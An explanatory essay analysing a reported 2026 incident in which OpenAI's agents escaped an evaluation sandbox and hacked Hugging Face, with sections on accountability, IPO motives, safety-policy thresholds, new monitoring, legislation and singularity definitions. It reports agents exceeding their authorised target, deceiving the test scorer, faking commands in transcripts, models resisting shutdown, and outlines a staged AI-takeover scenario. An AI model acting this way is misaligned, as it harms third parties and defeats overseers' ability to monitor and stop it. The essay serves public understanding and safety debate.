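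His point about the wording of the post is harder to dismiss. OpenAI made the models the subject of almost every sentence in its account of the attack. They "identified", "inferred" and "searched", and they were "hyperfocused" on the test. OpenAI itself appears mostly as the party that ran the evaluation and was now fixing the problems. It said it had switched off the usual filters, but it didn't call any decision a mistake.

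Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI's disclosure to a chemical company announcing that a very potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He told The National that nobody would admire the chemistry and that people would ask for accountability and better containers.

The comparison is useful because the chemical in it really is dangerous. An investigator would need to know that it dissolves containers, but the company that stored it badly would still be at fault. Similarly, no one told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI built them, weakened their safeguards and left them running without monitors.

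Some people reject the first half of this. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer security specialist Alan Woodward told Scientific American, which reported that the agent had pursued its objective much further than the researchers intended. A Bluesky user who argued with Newton wrote that the only intent in such a system comes from the prompt that starts it. But the prompt does not explain what happened. It assigned the agents a program to attack inside the test, and some of them noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task before they joined in.

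Newton was once careful about describing models in human terms, because doing so "risks absolving" the people who build them. He now thinks AI companies are responsible for how their models behave even though they do not fully control them. This seems right, and the lack of full control if anything makes the company's position worse, because a developer that knows it cannot fully predict its models has more reason to watch them.

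OpenAI may have had a legal reason to stress that its models acted without orders. Hutchins noted that the law on hacking by AI is unclear and that the offence usually depends on someone knowingly breaking in. The claim was self-serving but also true, since no one at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

If OpenAI hoped people would blame the model, it had little success. Delangue sent his demands to OpenAI's executives. Hutchins, Gebru and Chaudhry blamed the company, and reporters quoted them within days. The blame grew in August, when OpenAI admitted that earlier signals should have led to a quicker response. The "rogue" story probably had more effect on people who read only the headlines, but no one has measured that.

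### Was the singularity remark a pitch to investors?

The Russian security site SecurityLab made the most direct claim that Altman's remark on *Relentless* was aimed at investors. Its headline on 27 July was "Sam Altman is selling the singularity to the market right before OpenAI goes public". The article was milder, saying that because OpenAI might list its shares that year, his words looked like both a judgement about technology and an attempt to persuade the market that the changes were exceptionally large. Altman may have recorded the remark before he knew about the incident.

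On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026).

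On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its IPO to 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The business press was therefore already reporting, a month before the podcast came out, that the sale was probably not imminent, so SecurityLab's "right before" was too strong. A 2026 listing was still possible, since OpenAI had not ruled it out.

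The motive remains despite the delay, and may be stronger because of it. A company that postpones its sale to get a higher price benefits for longer when people believe its technology is about to change everything. OpenAI also needed large sums from private investors in the meantime.

Since July, OpenAI has gradually settled on 2027 for its public listing. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 11 September Altman ruled out 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, connects the comment with public alarm over a series of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. In early November OpenAI's president,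 Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By the start of December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of that year.

Private investors were also less eager than OpenAI had hoped. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It later lowered this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Some investors had cut their commitments while AI companies' share prices were falling, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). About $11 billion had arrived by early November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The lower valuation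 is still nearly 50% higher than the one from the spring.

None of this shows what Altman was trying to do in July. He could have been pitching to investors even if the pitch failed, and money might have come in without one. The share sale gives him a motive, which is only a reason to investigate the claim. Evidence that he acted on it might be a message about using the podcast to prepare the market, or a presentation to investors that repeated the remark. No such evidence appears to be public.

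The known facts about the remark are weak evidence that it was not hype. Altman was answering a question about his motivation, and he had been writing about such ideas since 2017. "The Gentle Singularity" came out in June 2025, a few months before he first publicly raised the possibility of a stock market listing. But OpenAI has needed investors for most of this period, so his consistency does not rule out hype. If the motive and the message are always present, their coinciding in July is almost no evidence either way.

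His other statements from the same week are more informative. On *Invest Like the Best*, released three days after *Relentless*, he said that the industry might have to pace AI development. That would be an awkward message for investors whose returns depend on fast growth, and someone carefully preparing a share sale might have left it out. A better example of grand language coinciding with financial news is from 8 June, although only the timing connects the two. Around the time OpenAI announced its filing, Altman published a statement of three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal artificial general intelligence for "everyone on Earth".

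Altman's explanation for the delay deserves the same caution as his critics' explanation for the remark. Safety may well have been one of his reasons in September, but OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, before the break-in. According to Ma, a leading consideration then was the stock-market debut of Musk's company SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly fallen. Safety is also a more attractive reason to give the public than waiting for a better price.

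## Was it a warning?

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but reveals a greater danger while there is still time to act on it. By 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, many people were calling the incident one, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an article in TIME. On 26 August OpenAI also called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". But people had different dangers in mind. Some thought developers were losing control of their models, some blamed weak security, and others were most worried about how good the models had become at hacking.

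### What did people think it warned of?

Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control, which researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from "future, much more powerful models" if OpenAI could not contain this one. The harm to Hugging Face was limited, but Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

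OpenAI lost control in the sense that it did not notice the attack in time to prevent it. Once its staff noticed, they could still stop the agents and lock the model away. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that a model its developer could no longer find or shut off would be a different and harder problem.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that the models had pursued the goal OpenAI set them, though in an unexpected way. He saw no sign that they had schemed or misled their users. He would be more worried by a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another. He said this the day after the disclosure, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that the agents had tried to deceive the test's automated scorer.

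Yoshua Bengio was more worried about the trend. He told Nolan that recent models were more inclined to "cheat, lie, and scheme to achieve a goal". In tests of how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone, for example, METR found that the model tried to cheat so often that METR could not measure its real ability with confidence.

Other critics, including Marcus Hutchins, who made the charge of recklessness, thought the incident mainly exposed bad security. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed because of the software-package service. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

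An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident looked from the outside like a big warning shot, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said OpenAI patched the escape routes it found but could not patch everything a creative AI might try. If the employee is right, the incident was a new warning mainly for people outside the company.

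OpenAI's first warning was about hacking. It wrote on 21 July that the attack showed models could use their hacking abilities against real systems, and that security had to keep pace. Its technical report predicted that criminals and other attackers would deliberately use groups of agents like these, and advised organisations everywhere to prepare. The warning is serious because better control of OpenAI's models would not stop someone from misusing another company's. It is also the most comfortable warning for OpenAI to give, because it draws attention away from OpenAI's own actions and towards what others might do.

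Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, responded by calling for a slowdown or pause in AI development. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Al Jazeera that if such problems persisted, the leading companies might have to slow down together to allow more investment in safety.

### How serious was the warning?

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, gave one of the gravest assessments. In a personal post the week their report came out, she called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get.

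Cotra compared it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier. At that time, a typical case involved a single agent editing a test so that its program would pass, or opening an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to defeat the scoring. She was also struck by their attempts to falsify records. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. These were mostly small trials, fairly easy to spot and aimed at the scorer, but the agents were altering the same transcripts a human investigator would read.

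She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought a takeover could begin inside an AI company and develop in stages:

1. Agents secretly keep a group of copies running on the company's computers, where staff do not know about them.
2. They weaken the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer and more capable models as the company builds them.
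3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect controls how it develops future models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which gives the group a route to physical power.

Cotra expected the best agents to be capable of the first stage within about six months. She feared that later groups would hide better and that companies might cover up what they found, so the next warning might be less clear.

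Some readers took her to mean that a takeover could happen within six months, and objected that AI would still lack most ways of seizing power by then. She added an explanation on 30 August, and her forecast seems to apply only to the first stage. Other readers thought OpenAI could have avoided the incident by testing on computers with no internet connection. One doubted that "rogue" was the right word for a system that was trying very hard to finish its task and had found that secrecy helped.

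The "50%" is hard to assess because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. It is best read as a statement of how alarmed she was. Her comparison with earlier cheating is much better supported, by transcripts and a nearly complete record of the message board. The later stages are speculative, and each depends on people continuing to give AI systems more power without noticing the problem. Her six-month forecast runs until about the end of February 2027, so it is too early to judge.

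### Had OpenAI crossed its own red line?

OpenAI had promised to stop developing a model if it became dangerous enough. The promise is in its *Preparedness Framework*, a safety policy first published in December 2023 and updated in April 2025. The policy has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

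A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal

If a model reaches this level, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

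Several policy advocates thought an OpenAI model had reached the company's Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune on 25 July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy led to the same conclusion. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

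Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first condition requires flaws of every severity, but the attack may not have included the most serious kind, which gives an attacker control over the core of a computer's operating system. The condition also requires success against many critical systems, but the agents are known to have broken into only one outside company's platform.

The second condition fits the incident better. OpenAI had given the agents a goal inside the test, and they planned the attack on Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI's technical report later stated that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the policy's wording. But the attack relied partly on credentials that people had left in public, and hundreds of agents shared the work. The policy's definition covers what a single model can do, and it is unclear how to apply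 it to many agents running on that model.

Another of Johnson's complaints is harder to answer. At the High level, the policy also calls for safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's intentions during heavy internal use. In February, OpenAI denied needing these for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, because that model could not work alone for long periods. The agents in July worked for days, and OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. By OpenAI's reasoning in February, the safeguards should have applied if the tests counted as heavy internal use.

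### How did OpenAI rate its models?

OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models were Critical. It promised a thorough review, and on 28 July it added that its safety committees would consider the results under the policy.

OpenAI gave the next answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), repeating that GPT-5.6 Sol was High. It said that Astra, an upcoming model, had not taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, but that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It gave no rating for the internal research model, which had done most of the damage. OpenAI had by then stopped all work on that model, so a Critical rating would have changed little in practice, but it would have shown that OpenAI had built and used a Critical model without the safeguards it had promised.

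OpenAI also decided to rewrite the policy. Most of it dated from 2023, and models were now reaching levels that its writers had only imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Senior staff in other teams took over its work, and different people are now responsible for biology and hacking. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but no single team now oversees all of these risks.

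On 3 September OpenAI introduced the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the Critical level for hacking, according to the Indian news site Mathrubhumi. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Less than a month earlier, the company had said for the first time that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

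Outside tests also found a large jump in ability. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite.

The clearest result came on 1 December from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier test networks and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As of April, no model had managed anything harder than AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended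 network.

| Model | Part in the July incident | OpenAI's hacking rating | Zero Energy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minor role at Hugging Face | High | Never solved |
| Internal research model | Most of the attack | None known to be public | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | None at Hugging Face | Critical | Solved in every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Critical | Solved in all 12 runs |

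AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network during the test. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, AISI thought the result supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

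GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network is some evidence that OpenAI was right to rate it High. It is weaker evidence about the internal research model, which was similar in size but was trained differently. It also does not show how dangerous either model was in July, when hundreds of agents were pooling their discoveries.

### What did OpenAI change?

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones and looked for better evidence that the models behaved as intended. That run was still on hold on 26 August.

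OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, until it did. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing had qualified, but a significant number of tasks were still paused. OpenAI prioritized safety research when moving work to the new environments.

The most direct remedy for the July incident was wider monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity with every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning and can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company is short of computing power, which may help explain why it had not monitored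 everything before.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI understood it had a problem but was wrong to think the problem was "mostly prosaic". He also complained that the company's technical report contained almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of its employees' reasoning.

### What did lawmakers and AI workers do?

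US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After consulting two other senior officials, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

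The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The incident therefore did not give the sponsors the idea for the bill, though it may have influenced when they introduced it and how they argued for it. A press report on Lieu's website, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure. The official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House, and there is no sign that it has become law.

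Ó hÉigeartaigh liked the idea of a kill switch but doubted it would be easy to build. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, he said that today's most advanced models often try to avoid shutdown in tests, and that more capable ones would be better at it. Developers would therefore also need to monitor models carefully and train them to accept being shut down. A model could resist by copying itself elsewhere, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, and researchers have already caught models trying all three.

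Ó hÉigeartaigh also pointed out that OpenAI's delay in noticing the attack would have given a more capable model plenty of time to get around a shutdown switch. A shutdown law would have done little in July without better monitoring.

The AI workers' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of the signatory list from that day has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. According to Willison, there were 1,324 signers by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

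The signers wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed that need "at some point in the future". The letter was about AI that builds better AI, not hacking. On 4 June, before the incident, Anthropic had already called for an option to slow or pause development. But the incident gave politicians a concrete reason to back the letter. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped models when he endorsed it on 4 August, in a statement from his office that also called for mandatory rules.

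California and New York had recently required large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only if they risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack, according to Booth. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that an earlier version would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. On 3 September the lawmakers who sponsored the strongest state laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

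State attorneys general looked at what OpenAI had already done. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition that accused the company of running the test without reasonable controls or oversight. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined the coalition, said it had 15 member states. Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for information, which it announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

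California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has yet ruled on this claim. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals may help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

### Was it only a failure of ordinary security?

Khlaaf's criticism suggests a less dramatic lesson. A computer with no network connection would have prevented this attack, however the agents behaved.

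The open connection explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a site that many of them knew was outside their task. That decision is an alignment problem. A more secure sandbox would have kept the agents in without changing what they were inclined to do.

Isolation also works only for some uses of AI. OpenAI can run a hacking test on a disconnected machine, but it sells agents that are useful because they can reach the internet, a customer's files and other companies' services. These agents have to stay within limits that they could break.

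In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months and would look for new holes if they had the same motives. She wanted common rules, enforced fairly on every company, and better ways to build models that are not motivated to cheat. Wildeford likewise told Booth that companies should improve containment but prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough".

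None of this excuses OpenAI's security. If developers do not yet know how to make a model reliably stay within its task, they have more reason to isolate and monitor it.

### Did later events confirm the warning?

Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

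Even AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine hacking tests, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

These cases make it hard to dismiss the July incident as a mistake peculiar to OpenAI. They do not show that such incidents became more common, because companies had a new reason to search their records and publish what they found. Some of the behaviour also predated the attack. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped a sandbox and emailed a researcher, though it had instructions to try to escape.

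OpenAI's warning about hacking ability has held up best. Two models released within months of the attack could break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into on every attempt. The worst fears about loss of control have not come true so far. There is no publicly known case of a model that its developer could not find or shut down.

The evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI built a test, based on the incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be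 true, because OpenAI's test covers the situation that led to the July attack, and a model that passes it could still overstep its limits in a different one.

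## Does the escape show that the singularity has begun?

The escape does not show that the singularity has begun under any of the definitions that made the word famous. Those definitions describe machines that surpass people or technology that transforms human life, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed neither. Evidence about AI doing AI research and mathematics is a better guide, and some of it is more favourable to Altman's remark.

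### The definitions of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the central idea of the singularity in 1965, though he didn't use that word. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

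*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's argument and called the event it described the Singularity. Vinge expected technology to create minds more intelligent than ours, through computers, large networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. These minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Superhuman intelligence was essential to his definition, and without it he thought people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still come true.

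The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He based the prediction on the steady exponential growth of information technology, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011). Kurzweil has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have made, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

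The three men differ most over whether people would keep control. Vinge thought they would not, Good hoped they could, and Kurzweil's definition leaves the question open.

### Fast growth and runaway growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that the function in this case is the rate of progress. Runaway growth reaches such a point, but ordinary exponential growth never does, however fast it is.

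The example below uses invented numbers to compare two schedules for building new generations of AI. In both schedules, each generation is twice as capable as the last.

*Illustration: steady and runaway growth*

| Generation | Capability (start = 1) | Steady: every generation takes one year | Runaway: each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Ready after 1 year | Ready after 1 year |
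| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 4 | 16 | 4 years | 1.875 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 1.998 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 years | 1.999998 years |

On the steady schedule, capability doubles every year, so after *t* years it is 2ᵗ, which becomes enormous but is finite on every date. On the runaway schedule, the waits between generations are 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. Each time a generation is ready, capability equals 2 ÷ (2 − *t*). This formula is undefined at *t* = 2 because it divides by zero.

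Growth can also speed up without becoming infinite in a finite time. If the generations took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each would take less time than the last, but the total time would grow without limit. A minimum development time would have a similar effect. If building and testing a new model took at least a month, the generations might take 12 months, then 6, 3 and 1.5, but after that they would take a month each. Capability would still double twelve times a year, which would feel like an explosion to people living through it, but the growth rate would no longer increase.

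Whether AI research could keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, much depends on whether doubling the research effort put into AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, makes the algorithms at least twice as good.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of its algorithms doubles the research effort. If the next doubling in quality needs twice as much work as the last, it takes as long as the last, and growth stays steady. If it needs only 1.5 times as much work, it takes three quarters as long, and growth keeps accelerating. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and growth slows.

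The curves look much the same early on. In the table, the first generation arrives after one year on both schedules, so someone living through that year could not tell which one they were on. This is one reason people can look at the same rapid progress and disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

### How the incident does on four tests

The definitions suggest three tests: whether AI is improving itself, whether it exceeds human intelligence, and whether it is beyond human prediction or control. Commentators on the incident added a fourth test, whether the AI has goals of its own.

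The escape looks most impressive on the control test. Brian Jackson, the analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, granted that "escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI" would be part of the singularity. Vinge would have expected an escape. He argued against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could safely confine superhuman machines and use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, he argued, the captives would surely find a way out.

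Although Vinge's argument shows that a vastly superior mind would probably escape, a system can escape without having such a mind. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that the company had connected to their sandboxes. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program with no intelligence at all, spread through the early internet much faster than he had intended.

OpenAI's staff also stopped the agents once they noticed them, whereas Vinge meant a runaway that nobody could stop. Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still shut these systems off. He also thought that OpenAI had given its models a big advantage by leaving out the usual safeguards, so their success did not show that AI is beyond control. His argument is fair, but he also called the hack "a drill", which is too mild because the agents attacked a real company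 without OpenAI's knowledge.

The incident was hard to predict only in the limited sense that OpenAI did not foresee agents attacking Hugging Face. By the singularity, Vinge meant a point at which all existing ways of understanding the world stop working. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI risk researcher at Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that the term means AI so capable, and advancing so fast, that it transforms civilisation in ways people cannot control or predict. Kurzweil's definition involves an irreversible change to human life. A week of emergency work at two companies falls far short of all three descriptions.

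The agents did some expert work, including finding flaws that the software's makers had not known about, and they worked in parallel, day and night. But most of the actions that Hugging Face recovered had failed, and the attack relied partly on credentials that people had left in public. The agents also spent much of their effort on a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, an understandable mistake that does not suggest superhuman insight.

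Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that human intelligence depends on having a body, needs and a stake in the world, and that humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. AI can beat nearly everyone at drafting a contract and still fail at things any child can do. This is a good objection to loose talk of AI "overtaking" people, but it is weaker against Good's definition. That definition does not need a single scale because it requires a machine to beat the best person at each activity, which rules out a machine that excels at some and fails at others.

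But a machine with uneven abilities could still set off Good's intelligence explosion if AI research was one of the things it did best. It would not need to write good novels or look after children. The agents' skill at hacking therefore matters less than how well similar models can design their successors.

Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". Riemer and Peter likewise write that AI systems act only on goals that people give them. They add that even in an agent, the surrounding software, rather than the model itself, stores the goal and feeds it back into the model at every step.

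Later evidence makes both statements look a little too strong. No one told the agents to study the scoring system through Hugging Face or to do work for one another. They came up with those aims themselves, and some lost sight of how their work would help with the test. It also doesn't matter much where a goal is stored, since a person who follows a plan from a notebook may have written the plan. But nearly everything the agents did stemmed from the test OpenAI had set, and they ran on OpenAI's computers and budgets. They had not begun to set independent goals or sustain themselves, so Jackson's conclusion still holds.

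The own-goals test is also less important than it sounds, because Good's argument applies equally to an obedient machine. If people tell a sufficiently capable machine to design a better one, and it does, the intelligence explosion can begin even if the machine has no goals of its own.

### Did the model learn nothing?

Riemer and Peter's strongest evidence is about self-improvement. They write that the model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and "learned nothing from what it did". A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training it and that stay the same while people use it. Making the model smarter takes another training run, with new data, thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy.

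That is correct about the weights, which did not change during the test, but misleading about the agents. Each agent kept a record of what it had tried and used the results to choose its next step. Agents also passed discoveries to one another through the message board. On 11 July, for example, agents in separate tests repeated an attack method that another agent had worked out, according to OpenAI. By 13 July, the group could do things that it could not do on 8 July.

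Some of the agents' experience may also have reached the weights indirectly. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal research model while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. If leaving notes on that board helped some attempts succeed, training would have rewarded those attempts and made agents more likely to leave notes. Agents running on the finished model did set up a new board soon after OpenAI wiped the old one. This does not prove a connection, because agents had invented the first board in May without an earlier one to learn from, and the July agents might have done the same.

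Even if experience with the old board shaped the model, this was not recursive self-improvement. People at OpenAI started the training run, chose its tasks and rewards, and supplied the computers. No agent is known to have been trying to build a better model. The model may have learned a habit of leaving notes, which is useful for teamwork but does not by itself make a model better at designing its successor. The process also happened at most once, because OpenAI then stopped training and using the internal research model.

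### What other experts concluded

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the most likely route to the singularity was AI rapidly designing future generations of AI. "We aren't there yet," he told Al Jazeera. He preferred "foothills of the singularity", a phrase Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had used in May. He pointed to several signs that AI was becoming more powerful, including AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and other sciences, the growing use of AI in programming, and new large-scale cybersecurity threats such as the escape.

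Marcus also thought "foothills" was the safer word. It is safer partly because it is vague. Hassabis did not say how far off the singularity was, though the word does place it in the future. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed such talk as speculation. His company sells the chips that much of the AI boom runs on, so he had no obvious commercial reason to play down the technology.

Marcus checked the singularity claim against several definitions and thought it failed all of them. To test it against Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet about AI he had made 18 months earlier, and by his count current AI could do no more than two. He also noted that some employers were hiring people again after boasting that AI had let them cut staff. This is reasonable evidence that AI had not yet replaced human workers in general, but weaker evidence against a feedback loop inside AI companies, which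 could start long before people in most offices noticed.

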